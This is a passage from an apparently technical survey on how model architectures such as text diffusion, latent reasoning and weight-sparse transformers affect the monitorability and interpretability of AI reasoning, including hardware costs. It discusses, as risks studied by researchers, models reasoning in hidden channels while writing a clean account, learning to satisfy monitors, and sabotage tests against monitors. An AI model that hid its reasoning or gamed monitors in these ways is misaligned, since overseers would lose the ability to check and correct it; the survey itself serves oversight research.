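Some of the loss may be reversible. *Monitorability Is Trainable* (2026) describes a form of post-training that substantially restored monitorability in models that had lost it, for example through pressure to write less or to satisfy a monitor. It also made undamaged models easier to monitor on three benchmarks. The risk is that a model learns to write whatever satisfies a monitor. The method aims to avoid this by not making the model better at controlling how legible its reasoning is. It has not been tested on a model with a wide hidden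 channel, which could write a clear account while doing its real reasoning in that channel.

### Limiting architectures or measuring monitorability

Researchers disagree about whether developers should promise to avoid certain designs or to pass certain tests. *What is the right way to do a ban on neuralese* (neuralese is a nickname for reasoning in internal numbers) opens with the case for tests. Under its proposal, companies would use a new model internally only if it fails to get sophisticated sabotage past a monitor, even after serious efforts to help it succeed. The monitor could use any interpretability tool that the company uses in practice. This rule targets the danger directly, whatever its cause, including better pretraining. It would also allow a latent-reasoning model that people learn to read by other means.

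Those who replied argue for settling the matter before training. Once a company has spent heavily on a model, everyone involved has reasons to interpret an ambiguous test generously, and starting again with a different design would be very expensive. Sabotage tests also cover only the misbehaviour that somebody thought to look for. And a new architecture might leave monitorability unchanged at first but make it fall faster with each generation, so that the company would already depend on the design by the time the trend was clear. The original proposer answers that it is easier to get a design withdrawn once there is proof of harm.

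Redwood's *Proposal for tracking the effects of architecture on monitorability* (2026) asks for disclosure instead of a ban. Companies would report the opaque serial depth of every general-purpose model, including internal prototypes, that is at least as capable as the best public model from six months earlier. Outside evaluators would verify the figures, possibly by interviewing staff, so companies would not have to reveal their designs. Companies would also share the results of monitoring tests and publish a policy on how they trade off performance against monitorability.

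Astra shows the weakness of relying on either approach alone. OpenAI measured a substantial fall and released the model anyway, arguing that Astra was better aligned and that new monitoring was in place. Critics of testing had predicted this kind of decision, whether or not it was the right one. But a limit of twice GPT-4's depth would also have allowed Astra. Depth limits are best suited to preventing very large jumps in depth, like the thousandfold increase from a long latent chain of thought, and tests are needed for smaller ones.

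A limit would also be a fairly small burden on developers at the moment. SMELT estimates that a developer who gives up looping needs about 7 to 22 per cent more training compute to reach the same loss. The burden of giving up latent feedback is much less certain, because nobody has published results for it at the scale of a leading model. If that burden turns out to be large, companies will find a voluntary limit much harder to keep.

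## Text diffusion models

Text diffusion greatly changes how well a model fits a GPU, at least when the chip serves only a few people, while looping barely changes it. An ordinary language model writes one token per pass through its layers, whereas a text diffusion model drafts a whole block of tokens at once and improves it over several passes. It carries some internal numbers from one pass to the next, so it could also do long reasoning that never appears in the text.

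### How a diffusion model writes

Text diffusion models learn to restore text that has been deliberately damaged. In masked diffusion, the most common version, a program picks a noise level *t* between 0 and 1 and hides each token with probability *t*. The model then predicts the hidden tokens, using the words before and after each one. To generate text, the model starts with all positions hidden and fills them in over several passes. The LLaDA models, from Ant Group and Renmin University of China, work this way.

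Tokens chosen in the same pass may not fit together, because the model picks each one independently of the others. Suppose "dark cloud" and "red sunset" would fit a sentence equally well. A model that picks both words in one pass will write "dark sunset" or "red cloud" half the time. Filling in fewer tokens per pass avoids this but is slower. *LLaDA2.1* (Bie, Cao and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of LLaDA that can also replace tokens it has already written, so it can guess earlier. Its fast mode averages 5.9 tokens per pass and scores 72.3 on average across benchmarks, while its careful mode averages 3.6 tokens and scores 73.5.

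Google DeepMind's DiffusionGemma starts from random tokens instead of hidden ones. According to the *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* (2026), it writes each block as follows:

1. It fills a "canvas" of 256 positions with random tokens.
2. In each pass, it calculates a probability for every token in its vocabulary at every position.
3. It keeps the tokens it is surest of and replaces the rest with new random ones. A later pass can still change a token that it kept.
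4. It stops when its uncertainty is very low and its best guesses are the same twice in a row. This takes about 12 passes on average, and the limit is 48.
5. It freezes the block and starts the next one, which can draw on all the earlier text.

Google made the model by retraining Gemma 4 26B, an ordinary mixture-of-experts model, on less than a tenth as many tokens as the original was trained on. The first stage of retraining taught it to repair damaged blocks. The second used reinforcement learning to improve its answers and reduce the number of passes, raising its output from 5 to nearly 20 tokens per pass.

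### One user or many

An ordinary model serving one user leaves most of the chip's arithmetic capacity idle, while a diffusion model uses that capacity to work on a whole block of tokens at once. On one H100, a DiffusionGemma pass takes 13.6 milliseconds and yields 19.7 tokens on average, or 1,456 tokens per second. Gemma 4 takes about 4.9 milliseconds per token, or 204 tokens per second. Speculative decoding, in which a fast drafting step proposes several tokens and the full model checks them together, raises Gemma 4's speed to 303 tokens per second.

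This advantage comes entirely from the hardware. DiffusionGemma processes 256 positions for about every 20 tokens it produces, so it does roughly 13 times as many operations per token as Gemma 4. It is still seven times faster because it performs about 90 times as many operations per second. On a chip that performed the same number of operations per second for both models, it would be about 13 times slower.

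Diffusion's advantage shrinks as more users share the chip. Suppose the chip can process 300 tokens in the time it takes to read the weights once, which is roughly true of the H100, and each diffusion pass turns 256 positions into 20 tokens. The table gives the total tokens produced in that time, ignoring attention and the complications of mixture-of-experts models.

| Users served at once | Ordinary model | Diffusion model |
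|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 20 |
| 10 | 10 | 23 |
| 100 | 100 | 23 |
| 300 | 300 | 23 |

The ordinary model can take on more users with almost no slowdown until it has 300. The diffusion model uses nearly all of the chip's computing capacity on its first user, so its extra operations slow it down as more users are added. In this simple calculation, the ordinary model overtakes it at about 23 users. Google measured the crossover at around 32 users, with software it had not yet tuned for serving users in groups.

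The crossover depends on how many tokens each pass yields, and early diffusion models did badly on that measure. *How Efficient Are Diffusion Language Models?* (Peng, Liu and colleagues, 2025) cites a test in which Llama 3 8B generated text 13.7 times as fast as LLaDA 8B, which settled only about one token per pass and recalculated the entire text each time. The paper also reports tests of a newer diffusion model that works in blocks. Accepting several tokens predicted with high confidence per pass raised its speed from 46 to as much as 142 tokens per second. This made it faster than an ordinary model for a single user, but it fell behind once the batch grew beyond two to four texts. *Beyond Next-Token Prediction* (Kim, Hooper and colleagues, 2025) reports the same pattern on another GPU and attributes it to arithmetic intensity. For short texts, this grows with the number of users in an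 ordinary model and with the number of users times the block size in a block diffusion model.

Whether hardware favours text diffusion depends on who is using the chip. Someone running a model on their own GPU has a strong reason to choose text diffusion, while a company with millions of users can keep its chips busy with an ordinary model. In 2025 Yazdanbakhsh gave text diffusion as an example of a design that developers might neglect for lack of efficient hardware. That worry now looks overstated for single users, partly because DiffusionGemma is a transformer and can use attention kernels that engineers tuned for ordinary transformers.

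### Speed and quality of the main systems

The DiffusionGemma team compared its model with Gemma 4 and other diffusion models. AIME is a mathematics competition, GPQA Diamond tests graduate-level science and LiveCodeBench tests programming. Speeds are averages over seven tests.

| Model | Tokens per second | AIME 2026 | GPQA Diamond | LiveCodeBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DiffusionGemma | 1,479 | 69.1 | 73.2 | 69.1 |
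| Gemma 4 26B, with speculative decoding | 303 | 88.3 | 82.3 | 77.1 |
| LLaDA 2.1 Flash, fast mode | 375 | 80.0 | 68.7 | 39.4 |
| Mercury 2, high reasoning effort | 600 | 91.7 | 75.2 | 79.4 |

The speeds are only loosely comparable. The two Google models ran on one H100 in 8-bit arithmetic, and LLaDA ran on eight newer B200s in 16-bit. The team could reach Mercury 2, a closed model from Inception Labs, only through its public service. Ant Group reports a much higher peak speed for LLaDA 2.1 Flash, 892 tokens per second, but on an easier coding test and with compressed weights. The comparison leaves out Gemini Diffusion, an experimental Google model from 2025 that is also closed. Kim and colleagues note that Google and Inception Labs have claimed speeds up to ten times those of strong ordinary models.

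DiffusionGemma is clearly worse than Gemma 4, the model it came from, but the reasons vary by task. Generating one token at a time with its retrained weights raises its AIME score from 69.1 to 84.2, so most of the loss on AIME comes from generating tokens in parallel. The same change raises its LiveCodeBench score only to 71.4, so most of the loss on that benchmark came with the retraining. DiffusionGemma also benefits less from long reasoning because its answers are shorter, averaging about 4,000 tokens against Gemma 4's 7,200.

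Models built for diffusion from the start may do better. *LLaDA MoE v2* (Zhu, Xu and colleagues, 2026) describes a model with 30 billion parameters, 3 billion active, trained on 23.5 trillion tokens. The model came close to Qwen3, an ordinary model of the same size, on several tests of knowledge, reasoning and coding, with about 65 per cent as many training tokens. If that holds for larger models, diffusion may need little or no extra computation in training, and its extra operations would matter only when the model generates text.

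### What passes between denoising steps

The speed would not be worth it if people could no longer follow the model's reasoning. Engels, McDougall and colleagues at Google DeepMind, which made the model, examined this in *How Transparent is DiffusionGemma?* (2026). They distinguish variable transparency (whether people can read snapshots of the model's working state) from algorithmic transparency (whether people can use those snapshots to work out how the model reached its answer).

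Each pass, or denoising step, sends two kinds of information to the next. One is the 256 tokens on the canvas, which anyone can read. The other is a list of numbers for each position, called a self-conditioning vector. If *p*(*v*) is the probability that the model gives to token *v* at that position, and *e*(*v*) is the list of numbers that represents *v* inside the model, then

self-conditioning vector = sum over all tokens *v* of *p*(*v*) × *e*(*v*)

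For example, a model that is 60 per cent sure of "cat" and 40 per cent sure of "dog" passes on a 60–40 blend of the two. The blend helps the model coordinate its guesses but also lets it consider several options without writing them down.

Engels and colleagues calculated upper bounds on opaque serial depth (the longest computation between readable points) for texts of 256,000 tokens.

| Model | Upper bound on depth | Relative to Gemma 4 26B |
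|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 26B | 21,235 | 1.0 |
| DiffusionGemma, if people can read what passes between steps | 23,571 | 1.1 |
| DiffusionGemma, if they cannot | 608,016 | 28.6 |

The largest figure assumes all 48 steps. With the usual 12 to 16, it would be about 150,000 to 200,000, or seven to ten times Gemma 4's. The bounds for these mixture-of-experts models are also too high, because the automatic calculator counts a sorting operation that adds no real depth.

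Much therefore depends on whether people can read the vectors. To test this, the team cut each vector down to a few likely tokens and spread the remaining probability evenly over the rest of the vocabulary. Keeping only the eight most likely tokens, or only those with a probability of at least 3 per cent, did not change performance on coding, mathematics and science tests. A short list of tokens can thus hold almost all the useful information in each vector.

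The words on that list could still be a private code. To test this, the team had the model answer 800 real user prompts and checked whether the listed tokens matched the final text. A token counted as explained if it matched, or was close in meaning to, the final token at that position or any within ten places of it. With the 3 per cent cut-off, more than 85 per cent of the tokens were explained even in the earliest steps. With the top-eight rule, many tokens were unexplained, especially in the late steps, when the model is nearly certain of one token and the other seven are mostly noise. This is good evidence that the vectors usually carry guesses about the final text. Engels and colleagues acknowledge that the unexplained tokens could still carry information, so the evidence is weaker for a model that is trying to hide something.

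### The monitoring tests

The team then tested monitorability directly, using 12 public task sets from OpenAI. In some, a hint or a user's opinion may sway the model, and a monitor that reads the whole response has to detect any influence. In others, the monitor has to identify the theorem the model must have used.

Six of the 12 sets did not allow a comparison. In five of these, at least one model did not react enough to the change in its prompt. In the sixth, which checks whether a model lies about a chart it never received, DiffusionGemma never misbehaved. On the other six sets, DiffusionGemma and Gemma 4 were similarly monitorable. DiffusionGemma's chains of thought were shorter on every set, although shorter chains usually make monitoring harder.

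The result is encouraging but narrow. None of the six comparisons involved deliberate deception, because the excluded sets include the one on deliberately failing a test of dangerous knowledge. A typical 4,000-token answer also spans about 16 canvases, which the model writes in order, much as an ordinary model writes tokens. Nobody has tested whether a monitor does as well when all the reasoning fits within one canvas.

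### Reasoning out of order

Within a canvas, DiffusionGemma can reason in ways that an ordinary model cannot. Engels and colleagues asked it how many square numbers lie between 400 and 800, with the answer to come before the reasoning. Early on, its predictions mixed two versions of the sentence, one with a one-digit answer and one with a two-digit answer. By step 4 its leading answer was 9. It then filled in the reasoning below and corrected the answer to 8. The finished text shows only the correct answer followed by an explanation.

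In another case, the model had to continue a number sequence but write "Gold" wherever a number ended in 3. When it succeeded, it often wrote the 3 first, used it to work out later numbers, and then replaced it with "Gold". The final text was therefore missing a necessary step in the reasoning, though the step was visible in the intermediate canvases. A monitor could read those too, but it would have to process several times as much text.

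Brown-Cohen and colleagues had warned of this problem. An ordinary chain of thought often sets out the reasoning in order, so it can serve as an explanation, but a series of readable snapshots may not explain the reasoning, even at the same opaque serial depth. The *DiffusionGemma Technical Report* overstates the transparency study's findings when it cites the study for "preserving the model's algorithmic transparency". The study found that the snapshots were mostly readable but that the process connecting them was harder to follow than in an ordinary model.

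However, snapshots might sometimes reveal more than an ordinary chain of thought. If the model produces its final answer in the first step and writes a justification over the next ten, the snapshots would show that.

### A design choice that kept the model readable

Engels and colleagues conclude that DiffusionGemma "retains most of the transparency benefits of autoregressive CoT", the chain of thought of an ordinary model. They credit this largely to particular choices in its design and training. The formula for the vectors it carries forward keeps them close to the representations of real tokens, so they have an obvious translation into words. The full-bandwidth transformer also carries extra information forward, but it feeds back its final internal state directly, and nothing ties that state to words.

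The technical report presents the vectors as a way to coordinate tokens chosen in parallel, so their readability may be a lucky side effect. Cutting the vectors down to a few tokens did not measurably reduce performance, so a developer could deliberately keep them readable by always running the model that way, and would keep nearly all of the speed.

Future models may not stay readable by default. Engels and colleagues warn that a different way of passing information between steps, or extensive reinforcement learning that rewards only final answers, could make the internal states much more opaque. Larger canvases would also let more of the reasoning happen out of order. Hardware trends may favor larger canvases, because GPU arithmetic speed keeps growing faster than memory speed, which leaves more idle capacity for them to use.

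## Weight-sparse transformers

Researchers at OpenAI designed weight-sparse transformers to be readable, and they are easier to read than ordinary transformers of equal performance. But they are so inefficient on present chips that the team doubts anyone will build a leading model this way. This makes them the most direct evidence that an interpretable design can lose partly because of hardware. DiffusionGemma, by contrast, stayed mostly readable while running several times faster than the model it came from.

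### Training with most weights at zero

In an ordinary transformer, each neuron connects to thousands of others, and most neurons respond to several unrelated things. A popular explanation, called superposition, is that the network represents more concepts than it has neurons, so it spreads each concept over many neurons. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) tried to discourage this by removing most of the connections.

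The models are small transformers in the style of GPT-2, OpenAI's 2019 language model, trained to predict Python code. After each training step, the training program sets all but the largest weights in every matrix to zero. The zeros can fall anywhere, so the sparsity is unstructured. The share of nonzero weights starts at 100 per cent and falls steadily over the first half of training, to about 1 in 1,000 in the sparsest models. The program also keeps only the strongest quarter of the signals at each point inside the model.

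To find out how a model does a task, the team looks for a circuit, a small set of parts that can do the task alone. They wrote 20 simple tasks, each a choice between two next tokens, such as whether to close a list with one bracket or two. A pruning program learns an on-off switch for every neuron and channel (a channel is one entry in the lists of numbers that layers pass along). It balances keeping errors on the task low against leaving few parts on. A part that is off stays at its average value over the training data, so it carries no information about the current text.

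When a sparse and a dense model had equal loss on ordinary code, the sparse model's circuits were about 16 times smaller. Disabling only those circuits made the model far worse at the task, which shows that they were necessary. Few interpretable designs have passed a comparison at equal performance. But both models were tiny by current standards, and circuit size is only an indirect measure of how well people understand a model.

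Setting more weights to zero makes the circuits smaller but the model less capable. Widening the model while keeping the same number of nonzero weights improves both. But on a GPU that multiplies full matrices, each added zero takes as much computation as a nonzero weight, so widening, the change that helps readability most, is one of the worst for hardware fit. The team struggled to keep models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights. The survey *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026) still lists this limit.

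### The circuit that closes a string

Python programmers can put text in single or double quotation marks, as long as the closing mark matches the opening one. One sparse model's circuit for choosing the closing mark has 12 nodes and 9 connections. It works like this:

1. In the first layer, one neuron is active at any opening quotation mark. Another is positive at a double mark and negative at a single one.
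2. In a later layer, an attention head uses the "any quotation mark" signal as its key and the "double or single" signal as its value.
3. At the end of the string, the head's query is always the same positive number. It matches the key at the opening mark and ignores the words in between.
4. The head copies the value from the opening mark to the current position. A positive value makes a double mark more likely, and a negative value makes a single mark more likely.

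The two neurons and the head's channels have 41 connections to the rest of the model, and this task uses 9 of them. With so few to check, someone might have found the circuit without knowing the task in advance. Other circuits are messier. The main parts of the bracket-counting circuit have 283 connections, and the team's description omits minor parts with another 1,217.

Even so, the bracket circuit let the team predict mistakes. The model measures how deeply a list is nested by averaging a signal for open brackets over all the text so far. This average falls as the text gets longer, so the model should mistake a long nested list for a flat one. The full model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. An unmatched bracket in a comment before the list caused the opposite mistake, where a flat list was treated as nested. Overseers would like this kind of warning about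 more serious behaviour, but the team worked out only three circuits by hand, chose them because they looked simple, and spent about a day on each.

### What a GPU does with scattered zeros

Gao and colleagues estimate that sparse models need 100 to 1,000 times as much compute to train and to run as dense models of similar capability. They explain much of this difference in an appendix on computer systems.

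Chips multiply matrices quickly by processing them in tiles, but with scattered zeros they waste most of that work. If 1 weight in 1,000 is nonzero, a tile of 128 by 128 weights contains about 16 nonzero weights and 16,368 zeros. Almost every tile contains at least one nonzero weight, so the chip can't save time by skipping tiles.

The alternative is to pick out the nonzero weights and multiply them on the GPU's ordinary cores, which don't need tiles. On an H100, these manage about 60 trillion operations per second, against 989 trillion for the tensor cores. If a fraction *p* of the weights is nonzero, the two methods take equal time when

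*p* / 60 = 1 / 989

which gives a *p* of about 6 per cent. Below that, the ordinary cores should win. In practice, the team found them faster only below 1 per cent. If that is the true break-even point, the ordinary cores did useful work at about a sixth of their peak rate, probably because they spent much of their time fetching scattered numbers.

Training also requires computation that sparse weights don't reduce. Each layer needs three matrix multiplications of equal size: one to compute its output, one to pass the error signal back, and one to work out how each weight should change. Sparse weights shrink the first two. The third multiplies two dense matrices, and the team has to compute the full result because a weight that is now zero may need to become nonzero again.

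Adam, the procedure that updates the weights, stores two running averages for every weight, including the zeros. In a model with 1 nonzero weight in 1,000, that makes 2,000 stored averages for each nonzero weight. Keeping only the most important averages made the models train noticeably worse. Selecting the largest weights after every step (top-k selection) also takes significant time, because the standard software sorts them. Searching for a cut-off value instead gave large speedups.

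Because of these costs, a better chip could help training only so much. Suppose a chip skipped every zero for free. The multiplication for the weight changes would still take a third of the original time. The network is also fairly dense early on: if the share of nonzero weights falls evenly from 100 per cent to almost nothing over the first half of training, it averages about 25 per cent over the whole run. The remaining time for the multiplications is therefore

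1/3 + (2/3 × 1/4) = 1/2

so even a perfect chip would only halve it. The training method would have to change as well. Gao and colleagues think that is feasible, for example by approximating the choice of weights or spreading it over many steps. They also tried cutting the weights within the first few steps and reached a similar final loss.

### How much of the cost is hardware

The paper does not separate the effects of hardware from those of optimisation, but some of the gap clearly comes from optimisation. Many neurons die during training, meaning that they stop contributing anything, so the computation spent on them is wasted. The team also suspects that its method is inefficient at exploring which weights to keep. Both problems raise the operations ratio and would remain on any chip.

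The split also depends on how the team counted compute, which the paper doesn't specify. The team chose not to rebuild its software around sparse kernels, so the figure of 100 to 1,000 probably includes multiplications by zero. In that case, a model with 1 nonzero weight in 1,000 does 0.1 to 1 times as many useful multiplications as the dense model it is compared with when processing a text. The table uses this assumption to estimate the compute needed to run such a model, ignoring the parts of a transformer that don't involve weights.

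| How the chip runs the sparse model | Cost relative to a dense model of similar capability |
|---|---|
| Tensor cores, zeros included | 100 to 1,000 |
| Ordinary cores, with break-even at 1 per cent | 10 to 100 |
| Ordinary cores at their speed on paper | 1.6 to 16 |
| A chip equally fast at scattered and dense arithmetic | 0.1 to 1 |

On these numbers, the utilisation ratio explains all of the sparse model's extra running time, and the sparse design would run at least as fast as the dense one on a neutral chip. But the team's range covers models of different sparsity. If a model with 1 nonzero weight in 100 takes 1,000 times as long to run as its dense rival, it needs ten times as many useful operations and would be slower on any chip. Publishing the useful operations and running time for one matched pair of models would greatly reduce this uncertainty.

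### Whether another chip could close the gap

Gao and colleagues argue that no chip could make sparse multiplication as efficient as dense multiplication. In a dense design, weights arrive in blocks and move along short, fixed paths between neighbouring multipliers. A sparse design has to send each weight separately to the right place, which requires wiring that can connect any source to any destination. That wiring takes up area that could have held more multipliers, so a sparse chip will always do fewer operations per second than a dense chip of the same size.

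This argument seems right, but it matters less than it appears to. It implies a lower bound on the utilisation ratio but doesn't establish how high that bound is, and a design that needs fewer operations can still do well despite a poor ratio. If wiring halved the number of multipliers, the last row of the table would change from 0.1–1 to 0.2–2, still far below 1,000.

Published designs suggest that the wiring is practical. *Enabling Unstructured Sparse Acceleration on Structured Sparse Accelerators* (2024) reports that support for scattered zeros added 32 to 38 per cent to the area of three research chips. *Systolic Sparse Tensor Slices* (2025) cites energy use up to 71 per cent higher than in dense designs, and adds that randomly placed zeros leave hardware idle in ways that are hard to predict. *VUSA* (2025) proposes a design that saves area by using fewer multipliers than a dense chip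 would need. However, engineers mostly design such chips for pruned networks (ordinary networks with the least useful weights deleted), which keep far more than 1 weight in 1,000. Idle hardware could be a much bigger problem for networks that keep only 1 in 1,000.

Nvidia's compromise, called 2:4 sparsity, requires at least two weights in every group of four neighbours to be zero. The chip stores the other two with a small index of their positions, which it uses to pick out the matching inputs. This needs little extra chip area but can at most double the speed. A model with 1 nonzero weight in 1,000 satisfies the rule almost automatically, but about 499 of every 500 multiplications the chip still performs would be by zero. Gao and colleagues tried the format and usually got less than a twofold speedup. *Compression Trinity* (2026) describes another difficulty: the backward pass uses the weight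 matrix with its rows and columns swapped, so the groups of four no longer line up with the order in which the chip reads them.

Better software can recover some of the speed lost on GPUs. *Sparser, Faster, Lighter Transformer Language Models* (Cetin, Peluchetti and colleagues, 2026) studies models with dense weights but sparse activations, in which most neurons output zero for any given token. A mild penalty during training raised the share of zeros in the feed-forward layers above 99 per cent with almost no loss of performance. Those layers do more than 80 per cent of the arithmetic in large models, and the zeros make two of their three matrix multiplications nearly unnecessary, so the models should run roughly twice as fast. With new kernels, written partly by Nvidia engineers, they ran up to 20.5 per cent faster and trained up to 21.9 per cent faster. This is progress, since official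 sparse kernels often run slower than dense ones, but most of the theoretical saving is still lost.

Cerebras makes a chip that suits scattered zeros much better. The CS-3 is a whole silicon wafer with about 900,000 small cores, each with its own memory. Together they can read about 21,000 trillion bytes per second, some 6,000 times the speed of an H100's off-chip memory, so the chip doesn't depend on reusing each number many times. The cores compute only when data arrives, so they can skip weights that are zero. Agarwalla, Gupta and colleagues (2024), several of whom work at Cerebras, report in *Enabling High-Sparsity Foundational Llama Models with Efficient Pretraining and Deployment* that the speedup for a large matrix multiplication came close to the theoretical maximum. They also set 70 per cent of the weights in Llama 2 7B to zero, in no regular pattern, and after more training the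 model kept 92 per cent of its average benchmark score.

That is still 300 nonzero weights in 1,000. Shah, Di and Becchi (2026) tested much sparser matrices in *Exploring Sparse Matrix Multiplication Kernels on the Cerebras CS-3*. With 90 per cent zeros, their program ran up to 100 times faster than an ordinary processor. Above 99 per cent, the advantage nearly disappeared, and the ordinary processor was sometimes faster. The program streamed the sparse matrix from a host computer, and each row needed so little arithmetic that the chip spent most of its time on communication. This result may not apply to language models, whose weights could stay in the chip's 44 gigabytes of memory. Neither test shows how a model with 99.9 per cent zeros would run on the chip.

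Ordinary processors have occasionally beaten GPUs by doing less work. *SLIDE* (Chen, Medini and colleagues, 2019) trained large networks that recommend products to customers. For each input, it used hashing (a quick way to look up similar items) to find the few neurons likely to respond, and it computed and updated only those. Training took one hour on a 44-core processor, against 3.5 hours for standard dense software on an Nvidia V100 GPU. On the processor, the same dense software took more than ten times as long as SLIDE. Moving the dense software to the GPU therefore made it only about three times faster, a smaller gain than switching to SLIDE on the processor. *Accelerating SLIDE Deep Learning on Modern CPUs* (2021) then made the program another two to seven times faster on the same hardware.

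SLIDE shows that the best algorithm can depend on the chip, but it is weak evidence about language models. Recommendation networks have enormous layers in which few neurons matter for a given input, which is close to the worst case for a GPU. The 44-core server processor SLIDE ran on isn't cheap either, and the method never spread to mainstream AI training. Later GPUs also have tensor cores, so a sparse program must now skip more work to run faster than a dense one.

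The brain is an example of hardware built for sparse connections. Each of its roughly 86 billion neurons connects to only thousands of others, and the whole brain uses very little power. It also supports the wiring argument, because wiring takes up close to half its volume and its neurons fire at most a few hundred times a second, while an H100's clock runs at nearly two billion cycles a second. So sparse hardware can support general intelligence if low power matters more than speed. But a sparse network isn't necessarily readable. Biologists published a wiring map of a worm with 302 neurons in 1986 and still can't fully predict the worm's behaviour from it.

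### Whether the circuits are real

A small circuit is useful to an overseer only if the model actually uses it. Drori (2026), in *Weight-sparse circuits may be interpretable yet unfaithful*, repeated the main experiment on simple English stories. Sparse models tended to have smaller circuits than dense ones, though on one of the three tasks the difference was small and some sparse models showed no advantage. The circuits also looked interpretable, but several tests suggested that the pruning program could produce circuits the original model didn't use.

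One test used a nonsense task in which the pruned model had to continue a sentence with "is" if the name in it was male and "when" if it was female. Pruning still found a circuit of about 30 nodes that was right more than 95 per cent of the time. The real task, choosing "he" or "she", needed about 10. If pruning can find a circuit for behaviour the model doesn't have, finding one is weak evidence about the model's actual behaviour.

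Another test used sentences with two people, where the model had to choose "him" or "her" to refer to the first. During pruning, the two people always had opposite genders, so a circuit could succeed by detecting the second person's gender and choosing the opposite pronoun. The full model was right 81 per cent of the time even when both people had the same gender, so it can't have relied on that shortcut. Many of the pruned circuits did rely on it, and got nearly all the same-gender sentences wrong. An overseer who trusted such a circuit would misunderstand how the model chooses pronouns, even if the circuit itself was easy to understand.

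Drori blames the pruning program rather than sparse training. Drori also set disabled parts to zero, whereas Gao and colleagues held them at their averages. Using averages may be more faithful, but in Drori's models it led to circuits of about 100 nodes for matching a pronoun to a name. Gao's team acknowledges that its circuits fail the strictest available tests of faithfulness. The 16-fold advantage therefore needs to be measured again with a better pruning method.

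Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, used no pruning. They removed one weight at a time and recorded where the model's predictions changed. A language model then wrote a short rule for when that weight matters, such as "at the words *import* and *from*". A rule passed if, on new text, restoring the weight only where the rule applied recovered at least 75 per cent of its effect, and restoring it everywhere else recovered at most 25 per cent. The table gives the share of sampled nonzero weights whose rules passed reliably on ten new pieces of text.

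| Model | Weights with a reliable rule |
|---|---|
| Gao and colleagues' sparse model | 15% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70m, an ordinary dense model | 0.4% |

Drori's two models give the fairest comparison because they share an architecture and training text. The sparse one has about six times the rate of weights with reliable rules, which is better evidence than circuit size that sparsity itself makes weights easier to understand. Still, at least 85 per cent of the nonzero weights have no reliable rule. Some of these probably have a clear purpose that the rules couldn't express, because they use only nearby tokens. The rules that passed also describe when a weight matters, not what it computes.

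### Reading dense models through sparse ones

In a post also called *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Leo Gao writes that the main hope is to train one fully interpretable model at about the level of GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model, and learn general principles from it. His team never expected sparse models to replace dense ones. GPT-3 took about 3 × 10<sup>23</sup> operations to train. A sparse equivalent would currently take 100 to 1,000 times as many, or 3 × 10<sup>25</sup> to 3 × 10<sup>26</sup>, which is within outside estimates for leading models of 2023 to 2025. A large company could afford that once for research, but hardly for every product. In *the difference between activation sparsity, circuit sparsity, and weight sparsity*, Gao describes having to train special models as a downside that the team accepts because the circuits are so clean.

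OpenAI's *Understanding neural networks through sparse circuits* (2025) describes two ways to reduce the compute that sparse models require. One is to develop more efficient training methods, and the other is to extract sparse circuits from existing dense models. The original paper took a first step toward extraction. The team trained a sparse model alongside a finished dense one and connected the two with "bridges", small translators placed before every attention and feed-forward step. Training rewarded accurate predictions when a computation began in one model and finished in the other.

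The team then changed the sparse model's readable "double or single quotation mark" channel and translated the change back to the dense model, which became much more likely to close a string with the wrong mark. A second experiment, on whether a line of code should end in a colon, had a weaker effect. Both experiments used four-layer models. Bridges still require a sparse model that takes a lot of compute to train, but Gao and colleagues suggest training it only on text that involves an important behaviour, such as deception. This would take much less compute than explaining everything a leading model does.

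Yan, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Sparse Weight Decomposition for Efficient Circuit Extraction*, skip the separate model. They approximate each dense weight matrix *W* as a product of two sparse ones:

*W* ≈ *A* × *B*

Each column of *A* and the matching row of *B* form a unit that reads from a few inputs and writes to a few outputs, and a researcher can switch it off like a neuron. When the team replaced all 48 attention and feed-forward matrices in GPT-2 Small this way and fine-tuned the nonzero numbers, the loss was 3.44. A sparse model trained from scratch, with the same 27 million nonzero weights, reached 3.45. The conversion used 20.6 million tokens, not counting GPT-2's original training data, while training from scratch used 2.9 billion. On two of four tasks, the circuits from the two methods were of broadly similar quality. On the other two, switching off the circuits found in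 the sparse-trained model barely hurt its performance, so those circuits weren't necessary.

If this works for large models, developers could train on dense hardware and inspect a sparse version, and the hardware penalty would matter much less for safety. The evidence doesn't go that far yet. Only 68 per cent of the weights in the GPT-2 comparison were zero, far below 99.9 per cent. In the largest model tested, Qwen3.5-27B, the team replaced only one matrix. A fine-tuned replacement with a similar loss may also reach its answers differently from the original, which is the same faithfulness problem Drori found.

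Other work from the same period changes dense models less. *Intrinsically Interpretable Attention via Sparse Post-Training* (2025) removes attention connections from a finished model while keeping its original loss, and finds that each task then depends mostly on a few heads and connections. In *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis*, Arora, Wu and colleagues leave the model unchanged. They report that circuits made of an ordinary language model's feed-forward neurons are as sparse as circuits found with sparse autoencoders, which are separate networks trained to split a model's signals into readable parts. Dense transformers may therefore be less tangled than people assume when they argue for sparse training.

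## Interpretable language models that run well on GPUs

Weight-sparse transformers run so slowly on GPUs that we can't use them to judge whether developers would adopt a fast interpretable design. Several other designs are meant to be interpretable but still spend nearly all their time on dense matrix multiplication, so their GPU utilisation should be close to that of an ordinary transformer. If developers ignore these designs too, poor hardware fit can't fully explain why interpretable designs go unused.

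### Mixture-of-experts models

In each layer of a mixture-of-experts model, a router scores all the experts (small feed-forward networks) for each token and runs only the few with the highest scores. The layer's output is

sum over the chosen experts *j* of *g*<sub>j</sub> × *E*<sub>j</sub>(*x*)

where *x* is the token's list of internal numbers, *E*<sub>j</sub> is an expert and *g*<sub>j</sub> is the weight the router gives it. Alibaba's Qwen3-30B-A3B has 128 experts in each of its 48 layers and uses 8 of them per token, so it stores about 30 billion weights but uses only about 3 billion at a time.

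This is structured sparsity. Most of the model is inactive for any one token, but the inactive weights come in large blocks that the chip can skip. The weights inside an expert are almost all nonzero, which is why Gao and colleagues class these models as weight-dense. The chip gathers the tokens routed to the same expert and multiplies them by that expert's full matrices. The main drawback is that each expert processes only a fraction of the tokens, on average a sixteenth of the batch when 8 of 128 experts are active. An H100 therefore needs about 4,800 tokens at a time, instead of 300, to keep its arithmetic units busy. Training batches are large enough to supply them.

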